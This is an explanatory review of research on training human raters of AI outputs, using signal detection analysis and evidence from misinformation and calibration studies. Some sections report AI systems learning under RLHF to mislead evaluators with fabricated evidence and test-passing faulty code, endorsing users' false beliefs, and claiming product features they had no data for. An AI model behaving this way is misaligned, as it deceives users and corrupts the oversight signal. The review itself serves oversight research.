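# Does training raters on checkable questions make them more accurate on questions without an answer key?

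## What are raters trained to do, and which questions have no answer key?

Raters are people whom AI developers pay or recruit to judge the outputs of AI systems. A rater might compare two answers to a medical question or mark a computer program as working or broken, and developers use these judgments to train and evaluate language models. One of the most harmful mistakes raters make is accepting a confident error, a wrong answer that a model states fluently and without signs of doubt. A proposed remedy is rater accuracy training, in which raters practise judging answers and learn which of their judgments were right. This requires questions with an answer key, a trusted record of the correct answers. But developers need human judgment most on questions without a key, because a computer can often check answers when there is one. The training is therefore much more useful if the skill carries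 over to those questions. No published experiment appears to have trained raters on checkable AI answers and then measured their accuracy on uncheckable ones, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

### How ratings become a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples of instructions and responses. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model so its responses score higher with the reward model.

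Absolute scores from different people tend to be inconsistent. For that reason, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, raters usually see two outputs and say which is better. The reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y to an alternative y′ is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

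A difference of zero means a 50% chance that the rater picks y, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Developers fit r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

This formula does not measure whether an answer is true. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. Lambert describes a typical purchase of such data as a six-week contract with weekly deliveries, in which the early batches serve partly to calibrate the work and buyers discard more of them than of later ones. Developers repeat the process as the model changes. It is not public how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI systems.

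### Why the result can be confident errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a human rater with limited time thinks it is correct, and what the reward model predicts. During training, the language model receives only the reward model's score. If raters favour an assured tone or a plausible citation, the reward model will score answers with those features higher too. Training can then raise the score by making answers more correct or by making them look more correct, and the latter may be easier on hard tasks.

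To test this, the team hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge Python programs, with ten minutes per program. The experimenters held the answer keys. Across three set-ups, RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. After RLHF, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one reading set-up, from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

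Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the evaluators had not become lazy. The later outputs were more misleading. Fabricated evidence was more convincing, arguments for wrong choices were more coherent, and faulty programs passed the few simple tests that an evaluator would write. When the researchers used true correctness as the reward instead, the resulting model misled people far less often, so the problem was the flawed reward signal rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by current standards, at about seven billion parameters, and the study covered only two kinds of task.

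Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which optimisation spreads a bad trait. Suppose that a share p of the starting model's answers to some prompt have the trait. In the idealised case, optimisation changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers with the trait, m₀ is the average among answers without it, Z is the average over all answers, and β sets the strength of the optimisation. The trait spreads exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. When β is small, this means the trait spreads if answers with it get a higher average reward than answers without it.

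The paper is about sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but its theorem covers any trait that an answer has or lacks, including confident error. For each test prompt, the researchers used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Selecting the top-scoring answer from increasingly large samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Better raters could make correct answers score higher on more prompts, so that optimisation suppresses the error there instead of spreading it.

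The problem may be worse where the model lacks the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b and tuned for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before tuning and 84.5% after. When its data showed that the feature was absent or unsuitable, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Raters who try to check facts might produce a much smaller effect, because satisfaction is a cruder target than a careful verdict on correctness.

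### One cycle of rater accuracy training

Managers of data-labelling projects have long used practice questions with known answers. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from the financial data company Bloomberg, calls them "gold" tasks. Managers use them to train or score raters.

Suppose a trainee has to grade an AI's answer to this question. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it gives the right result 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. If a patient tests positive, how likely is it that the patient has the disease? The AI's answer, in three tidy sentences, is 99%. The trainee marks it correct with 90% confidence, then sees the correct answer, about 9%, and an explanation. Among 100,000 people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy. The system records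 the mistake and the trainee's confidence, then shows the next question. After a few dozen questions, a manager compares the trainee's score with a threshold and decides whether the trainee starts live work, practises more or leaves.

Real projects train annotators in much the same way. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a pilot round of 100 gold-labelled samples, followed by individual error reports and group discussions. Only annotators whose agreement with expert labels met the threshold continued. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring, annotators studied worked examples, labelled 15 or 30 pilot items and needed at least 80% agreement with the gold labels. Checks can continue after training. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment during Bangladesh's July uprising, gold items made up 2% of live work,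 and the project paused and retrained annotators who fell below the required agreement. Tseng and colleagues recommend using at least 5% gold items, and more for beginners, and making them indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

Less is known about how raters are trained for the large commercial models. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their work, Meta's Llama 2 paper mentions tests of reading, writing, guideline knowledge and grading responses. These tests were for people who worked on the demonstration data, and it is unclear whether the preference raters also took them.

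These courses do not all teach the same kind of accuracy. The Polish project scored trainees against experts' ratings, and the tutoring project scored them against labels for categories of pedagogical risk. A trainee could pass either course by learning to apply the project's guidelines as its experts do. In the disease-test example, arithmetic determines the correct answer, whatever the experts think. Transfer to questions without an answer key concerns this stricter kind of accuracy, and high agreement with a project's guidelines is weak evidence for it.

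### Five kinds of question

Whether anyone can score a rating depends on what has become of the key.

1. The key exists, but the rater cannot see it. The disease-test item is like this until the reveal, and so were the reading questions that Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators.
2. The key exists or could exist, but it is costly to obtain. Does a forty-page contract conflict with any state law? Several attorneys with unlimited time could probably settle that. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives an idea of the price, and few projects could pay it for every item.
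3. The key arrives later. A forecast of whether a bill will pass is the plainest example of such a delayed-resolution question. Advice can work the same way, since a buyer finds out after the purchase whether a laptop suits the job. *RLHS* (2025) reports that evaluators who saw simulated later outcomes before giving feedback produced more useful models than evaluators who reacted at once.
4. A true answer exists, but nobody will ever learn it. Some definite number of people stood in the Roman Forum at noon on the day Caesar died. No one counted them, and no one can now.
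5. There is no agreed standard of correctness. Which of two eulogies is more moving? Accuracy is undefined here, because a rating has nothing to match. A researcher can measure whether raters agree with one another, or with their own verdicts a week later, but that is consistency.

A question is unverifiable if no answer key is available when someone makes the rating or uses it. The key may be missing because nobody has paid for it, because it will only arrive later, because the answer can't be known, or because there is no standard for a correct answer. A researcher can eventually score a contract by paying for a key and a forecast by waiting for one, but neither approach will produce a score for the Forum. A single AI answer can also mix several kinds of question. A reply about cancer treatment may state a dose that a pharmacist can look up, a prognosis that can be checked later, and a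 view on whether the extra months are worth the side effects.

### Measuring skill and transfer

Percentage correct can mislead as a measure of training, because raters can sometimes raise it by calling more answers wrong. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates sensitivity from response bias. Sensitivity is how well a rater tells wrong answers from right ones, and response bias is how prone the rater is to call an answer wrong regardless of its quality.

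Let H be the share of wrong answers that the rater flags as wrong, and F the share of right answers that the rater flags by mistake. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Sensitivity is d′. It is zero for a rater who flags right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as the two rates separate. Response bias is c. A positive value means that the rater leans towards letting answers pass, a negative one that the rater leans towards objecting. Invented numbers show why both matter:

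| Rater | H | F | d′ | c | Correct when 80% of answers are wrong | Correct when 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 64% | 78% |
| After, more suspicious | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 76% | 62% |
| After, more discerning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% | 80% |

The suspicious rater scores twelve points higher on a practice set full of errors and sixteen points lower on live work, where errors are rare, even though the rater's sensitivity hasn't changed.

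The formulas suit raters who judge one answer at a time. They assume that a rater's impressions of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with equal spread. If a rater flags all or none of the items in a group, z is infinite and the analyst has to apply a correction. Most importantly, the formulas need both H and F. The acceptance rates from Wen and colleagues correspond to 1 − H, so H fell from 59.0% to 34.9% in the first reading set-up. Without a matching F, that drop could reflect poorer discernment, a greater willingness to approve, or both.

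Transfer is improvement on items unlike those used in training. The transfer ratio expresses its size:

transfer ratio = (gain on untrained items) / (gain on items like the training ones)

Suppose that training on medical answers raises d′ by 0.60 on new medical items and by 0.15 on legal ones. The ratio of the legal gain to the medical gain is 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the whole gain carried over, 0 that none did, and a negative value that the training made raters worse on legal items. The medical test items must also be new, or raters' memory of them will inflate the medical gain. A comparison group should take the same tests without the training, since people may improve through repetition alone. If the medical gain is close to zero, small measurement errors can change the ratio greatly, so it is best left out.

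The untrained items may come from another subject (a domain shift) or be harder (a difficulty shift). In either case, a researcher can calculate the ratio only if these items have an answer key, because the numerator depends on it.

### Where the question comes from

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, ran into this difficulty in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which discusses debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. They expected debate to help strong judges reach answers they couldn't reach unaided, but to lead weak judges to reward convincing falsehoods. They wanted social scientists to study, among other questions, whether skill at judging carries over from one domain to another and whether people can be trained to judge better.

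They wrote that expertise in one field often does not transfer to another, but that skill at evaluating arguments might. As another reason for hope, they cited forecasting, where brief training had improved people's predictions a year or two later. If judging ability did not transfer, they would have little confidence in debate on new questions, especially those without an independent source of truth.

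Developers could not tell whether the judge had chosen correctly without a source of truth, and if they had one, they could train a model on it directly. Irving and Askell proposed starting in domains where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not, with false answers plausible enough to make the test informative. They worried most that a method would appear to work in experiments when it does not.

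Irving and Askell depart from the rule in their own appendix, which reproduces an informal debate on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problems. The question had no proven answer at the time. Both debaters held the same expert belief, one of them argued against it, and every judge picked the honest debater. The judges had matched expert opinion, which a later proof could in principle have shown to be mistaken. Irving and Askell said that the transcript was an illustration and not data.

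The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds on their paper in its current research agenda. AISI's *Cognitive Science* page describes the problem as systematic human error. Limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots can push ratings in a consistent direction, and collecting more ratings of the same sort will not cancel an error that raters share. AISI assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do, and that each output has a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it immediately. The agenda therefore doesn't cover questions with no standard of correctness.

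AISI treats this as a mechanism design problem, meaning how to arrange a rating process so that fallible judges still produce a good signal. It lists eight examples of such problems, including how to weight ratings by confidence, pool several raters, let raters confer, and give them AI assistants, and whether people can learn how much time to give each judgment. The list does not include practice on questions with known answers, or whether its benefits would carry over to questions without known answers.

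## What do raters go by when they cannot check an answer?

A rater who can solve a problem or look up the answer can compare the result with what the AI wrote. A rater who can do neither has to judge by features of the answer, such as how confident it sounds, how long it is, whether it cites anything and whether its steps seem to follow. Psychologists call such features cues, and those that concern form or style are surface cues. Untrained people rely heavily on surface cues, and rater accuracy training would have to change that. The experiments on this habit tested only how people judge without training, and most recruited members of the public or students rather than professional raters.

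### When a cue is worth following

Relying on cues is often sensible. A cue helps whenever it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. If it appears in a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, then

odds that the answer is right, after seeing the cue = odds before × a/b.

Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and 80% of the right answers cite a source but only 40% of the wrong ones do. The factor a/b is 80% divided by 40%, or 2, so a citation raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 67%. If a newer model also cites sources in 80% of its wrong answers, the factor falls to 1 and the chance returns to 50%. A cue's validity, meaning the strength of its link with truth, depends on the answers and not on the rater, so it can drop without the rater noticing. RLHF can cause such a drop, as with the fabricated evidence that Wen and colleagues saw.

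Confident wording can be a very poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer multiple-choice questions in five languages, with a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in each answer. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its phrase expressed strong confidence, but 15% of those answers were still wrong. For each of two Llama models, accuracy was about the same whether the phrase expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence, and 49% of the smaller model's strongly confident answers were wrong.

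The researchers then tested how people respond to such phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave them hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. Doing so might be reasonable with GPT-4o, but with the smaller Llama model it would lead to a wrong answer about half the time, and people can't tell from the wording which model wrote the reply.

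Hedging did not reliably make people careful either. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. People also tend to rely more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones.

### Length, citations and explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that an AI's answer was correct. The questions were academic multiple-choice items or trivia, and participants had no answer key. The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to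 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models' own internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of how sure the model was, with no reasons. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with answers the model rated as doubtful. In these ratings, people told correct from incorrect answers better for all three models because the wording was now a valid cue, although their own judgment had not improved.

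Citations can become an unreliable cue in the same way. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed which search-based AI answers users prefer. Citations that supported the claim beside them raised an answer's appeal (regression coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users seemed to respond to the presence of a citation without checking what it said.

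Replacing people with AI judges would not necessarily fix this. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that four AI judges, which could not open the sources, favoured answers with more diverse citations more strongly than people did. Their response to the total number of citations was mixed, and one judge clearly preferred answers with fewer.

A detailed scoring form may not help much either. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators scored four chatbots over three rounds, at first on separate criteria such as correctness, depth and consistency. They often confused the criteria and seemed to score their overall impression, which improved with the length of the answer and the number of references. One question in the last round asked about changes in a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Gemini correctly said the charter did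 not exist, then listed changes anyway, and no evaluator reported the problem. The evaluators were all academics from the research team and knew the purpose of the study. With only three evaluators, the study illustrates how such lapses happen but can't measure how common they are.

Explanations can raise trust in both right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. They chose questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong. When participants saw only a bare answer, they agreed with it 67.2% of the time when it was right and 78.2% when it was wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement to 78.2% for right answers and 82.8% for wrong ones. Participants rated the quality of the justification at about 5.5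 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong.

Sources worked better. When shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is often not true of the citations that AI systems give. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not, but people who open sources may also be more careful in other ways. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had disagreed with the AI because it gave no sources, a rule that works only as long as wrong answers come with fewer sources than right ones.

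### When people cannot verify the solution

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted to study people who could follow an explanation but not check the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct verdict.

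The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the AI's answer. A second also saw the AI's reasoning trace, the long working text it produced before answering, and a third saw a short summary of that trace. A fourth saw an after-the-fact explanation, written by another model to support the answer. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer. The table gives the acceptance rates, with sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) calculated from them.

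| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against the answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results fit this conclusion best for the after-the-fact explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. They fit it less well for the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. People told right answers from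 wrong ones about as well with traces as with arguments for and against, and accuracy was 60.4% in both conditions. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though by less.

The conditions differed more clearly in response bias. Traces and after-the-fact explanations made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. With two-sided arguments, this willingness barely changed and people accepted wrong answers least often, which is an advantage when a missed error could do serious harm. However, each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments and has a standard error of around five percentage points, so the seven-point drop in accepted errors could easily be due to chance.

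Feeling helped by a trace was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When participants said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time.

### Lacking the knowledge, or not using it

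A rater may accept a wrong answer because they don't know enough to see the error, or because the answer's confident style or apparent thoroughness discourages them from using what they know. The acceptance rate does not show which of the two happened.

Lack of knowledge was clearly part of the problem for participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, who gave their own answers after seeing the AI's. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. Relying less on the AI would not have helped them. When the AI's wording matched its confidence, participants became better at recognising doubtful answers but no better at finding the right ones.

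Readers needed no special knowledge to catch some of the wrong answers used by Kim and colleagues. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions like this. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong explanations that were consistent. So some readers noticed the contradictions. Those who still agreed may have trusted the confident opening over the figures, or they may not have read closely.

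Before seeing the AI's answer, participants in the engineering-exam study said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Those who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only its answer, but 63.6% with a reasoning trace and 61.5% with arguments for and against. The extra text may have led some of them to abandon a sound judgment. Among people who said they could not solve the problem, both formats raised accuracy, from 46.7% to 58.9% with the reasoning trace and 56.7% with the arguments. The comparison is weak because different people took part in each condition, some who claimed to know the answer may have been mistaken, and few participants probably knew it.

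People can do much better when they are able to check each step. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them AI solutions to problems such as school arithmetic and logic puzzles. Some of the solutions contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions. When the solution set out a plan before carrying it out, they located 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of correct solutions. Participants nonetheless liked the planned format best overall. Presentation therefore affects how well people use what they know, and their preferences are a poor guide to which presentation helps.

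An experiment could separate the two failures by asking raters to answer each question alone before they see the AI's answer. If a rater answers correctly and then accepts a wrong answer from the AI, the problem is not missing knowledge. If the rater cannot answer alone, the experimenter would then supply the relevant facts and check whether the rater notices the AI's error.

Training could plausibly teach raters to use knowledge they already have. They can learn to check an answer's numbers with arithmetic, compare its opening claim with its details, open its sources, and give no credit for length or tone. Feedback on questions with known answers shows raters which errors they would have caught with these checks. The habits don't depend on a particular subject, so they have a reasonable chance of transferring to other questions. However, practice on one set of errors could also teach raters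 new surface cues that fail elsewhere.

Training is much less likely to make up for missing knowledge. Practice on medical answers may teach raters some medicine, but it won't teach them the statute that makes a legal answer wrong. It might still teach them to recognise when they don't know enough to judge an answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people in its fact-checking experiments had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgments were wrong. If feedback made raters less confident when they were wrong, a project could send those answers to a specialist or give the rater a reliable source, instead of recording a guess as a verdict.

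## Does training make raters more accurate or only more suspicious?

Feedback might teach raters to doubt themselves when they are wrong, or just to doubt everything. A trainee who has just seen a run of confident errors may start objecting to more answers, whether or not they are correct, and this alone would raise the trainee's score on a practice set full of errors. Psychologists have had to separate the same two effects when training people to spot fake news, detect lies or judge their own confidence, although those trainees were not rating AI answers for a developer.

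### How suspicion alone can raise a score

The suspicious rater in the earlier invented example went from flagging 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones to flagging 80% and 40%. Sensitivity stayed at about 1.1, yet the score rose on a practice set full of errors and fell on live work, where errors were rare. If H and F are again the shares of wrong and right answers that the rater flags, and w is the share of answers that are wrong, then

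change in accuracy = w × (rise in H) − (1 − w) × (rise in F).

H and F both rose by 20 points here, so on a balanced set the two terms cancel and the score stays at 70%.

A balanced gold set only partly protects against mistaking suspicion for accuracy. A very lenient rater with the same sensitivity might flag 40% of wrong answers and 9% of right ones, which gives 66% accuracy on that set. If that rater becomes more suspicious and flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, accuracy rises to 70% even though sensitivity hasn't improved.

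A cleaner test is to show the rater one right and one wrong answer to the same question and ask which is wrong. Being suspicious of both doesn't help the rater choose. Under the usual normal-curve assumptions, the expected score is the share of a standard normal distribution below d′/√2, which is 78% for this rater both before and after training. A rater who learned to flag 80% of wrong answers while still flagging only 20% of right ones would score 88%. This matters for RLHF because preference raters usually compare two answers. A course that makes them more suspicious of every answer would raise their scores on a test of single answers without changing their preferences.

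### Lower confidence without better judgment

Confidence can shift in the same way. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course. The course took three to four hours and gave feedback on several rounds of general-knowledge questions. In each test, the analysts judged 20 true/false statements comparing the populations of two cities and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. For another 20 questions, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

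The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course and considerably better after it. The gap between their stated confidence and their success rate shrank by about one standard deviation. If Kelly and Mandel had tested only ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success.

On the true/false statements, however, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more so after it. They got 80% right before and 76% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Since their underconfidence grew while their accuracy fell by four points, their average confidence must have fallen by more than four points. If they had become better at sensing what they knew, their confidence here should have risen.

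Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered analysts' confidence and did not improve their ability to monitor their own judgments. They also note that analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other (the correlation was −0.06). This is weaker support than it may seem, because a score based on 20 questions is noisy and noise hides correlations. Their conclusion is better supported by the fact that results on the two tasks moved in opposite directions.

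The content of the course may explain the result. It focused on overconfidence, and analysts were taught to begin with extremely wide ranges. In one exercise, they had to assume that their answer was wrong and explain why. A rater course built around confident errors would similarly emphasize doubt. The study had no control group, so repetition might account for part of the change, although the researchers had used earlier data to match the difficulty of the two tests. The analysts were also judging their own answers rather than someone else's.

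### Games that teach people to spot fake news

The longest dispute over this problem concerns Bad News, an online game that more than a million people have played. In about 15 minutes, players pose as creators of fake news and learn six manipulation techniques, such as impersonating experts and spreading conspiracy theories. The game's designers call this inoculation, because a weak dose of misinformation is supposed to build resistance to misinformation encountered later. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game, and researchers took this as a sign that they had become better at spotting misinformation.

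*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five papers on Bad News and on Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19. Some of the original researchers had collected ratings of true headlines but left them out of the main analysis. With those ratings included, the reanalysis could separate discernment, measured by the AUC, from a general readiness to call news false. The suspicion index below runs from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning more suspicion.

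| Group | AUC before and after | Suspicion before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 players | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 players | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Tetris, 102 players in the same study | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Bad News, 58 players | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 151 players | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Comparison group for Go Viral!, 235 people | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

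All four groups that played one of the fake-news games became more suspicious. Their discernment improved little or not at all, and most of the improvement among Go Viral! players also appeared in people who had not played it.

The largest study shows a reliable improvement in discernment, but its headlines were poorly matched. The researchers invented the false ones, while the true ones came from major news events that many players would have recognised. A player who becomes wary of anything unfamiliar will reject more of the invented headlines and still believe the famous ones. This raises the AUC even though the player has learned nothing about telling true from false. The same could happen with gold items if the right answers in a set are obviously right and the wrong ones are obscure. Raters who had only become more suspicious would then appear more accurate, even in a signal detection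 analysis.

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) repeated one of the original experiments with 353 Canadian students. The original used 18 false tweets and three true ones, so they raised the number of true tweets to eight, alongside 24 false ones. Among students who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, which reproduced the original finding. Their belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51 standard deviations, and their ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change.

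One apparent exception, a study of 1,002 people in India, found a moderate improvement in discernment, but its second set of headlines may have been easier than its first. Everyone saw one set before the game and the other afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, used the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and swapped the order of the sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discernment. Among participants who saw the headlines in the original order, only suspicion increased.

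Supporters of the games have replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments on games and videos with 37,025 participants. They report that the games and videos improved discernment and did not increase general suspicion, the opposite of what the critics had found.

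The psychologist Tom Stafford considers this strong evidence but is not fully convinced. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he explains that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If the group's false headlines share some unrealistic giveaway, people could learn to spot it without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind would not fix this. Stafford also points to an independent 2024 study that found more suspicion and no better discernment. The pooled sample is large enough that its result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't settle whether the skill works on headlines that other people have chosen. The independent tests so far suggest that it often does not.

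Neither game works quite like rater training, because players learn a list of techniques and don't practise judging items. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, came closer by adding exercises with feedback. Seabrooke and colleagues list signal detection results for one of these experiments, which had 2,558 participants. People who only played the game became more suspicious by 0.35 standard deviations, and their discernment did not reliably change. With the feedback exercises, suspicion rose by only 0.16 standard deviations and discernment by 0.06, a tiny gain.

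Another experiment in their list is even closer to rater training. Some of its 282 American participants practised sorting true from fake headlines and learned after each one whether they had been right. Others played Bad News or had no training. The groups did not differ in discernment on a final test.

Extra suspicion is especially unhelpful when people judge news, because they are already sceptical of it. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering more than 194,000 participants and found that people judged false stories more accurately than true ones. People who judge AI answers may have the opposite bias. Palod and colleagues' participants, who graded engineering-exam solutions, leaned towards acceptance in every condition. Some extra suspicion would have brought them closer to neutral but would not have helped them tell good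 solutions from bad.

### What warnings and sham courses reveal

One of the simplest ways to make people more suspicious is to warn them that some content may be false without saying which parts. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

Warnings about AI errors may be an exception to the pattern in the news studies. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed people AI-generated content that was genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated, with or without a warning that it might be inaccurate. The warning helped people detect hallucinations and had no significant effect on how truthful they found the genuine content. Still, trust in the genuine content may have fallen by too little to reach statistical significance. Mild suspicion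 could also affect doubtful passages more than plainly true ones, as with the famous headlines in the largest Bad News study.

The warning contained no new knowledge, so if the improvement is real, it presumably came from people reading more carefully. Research on lie detection suggests that whole courses can work this way too. Courses that teach the supposed bodily signs of lying tend to improve people's accuracy a little, although those signs are weakly and inconsistently related to lying. To find out why, deception researchers compared real training with bogus training, in which people learned useless cues, and with no training.

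In the first experiment, the group with bogus training was the most accurate of the three, but that result did not recur in the second. The researchers then coded how the speakers in their recordings had behaved and built a course around cues that were valid for those recordings. Valid training now had the expected advantage. Across the series, valid training was never much better than bogus training, and bogus training was sometimes significantly better than no training. Being told to look for lies may be enough to make people examine a message more critically.

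A trial of rater training therefore needs more than an untrained comparison group. If trained raters do better than people who went straight to the test, they may have improved just by spending an afternoon thinking about errors, rather than from anything the course taught them. A fairer comparison group would take a course that is as long and seems as serious but teaches nothing useful about wrong answers.

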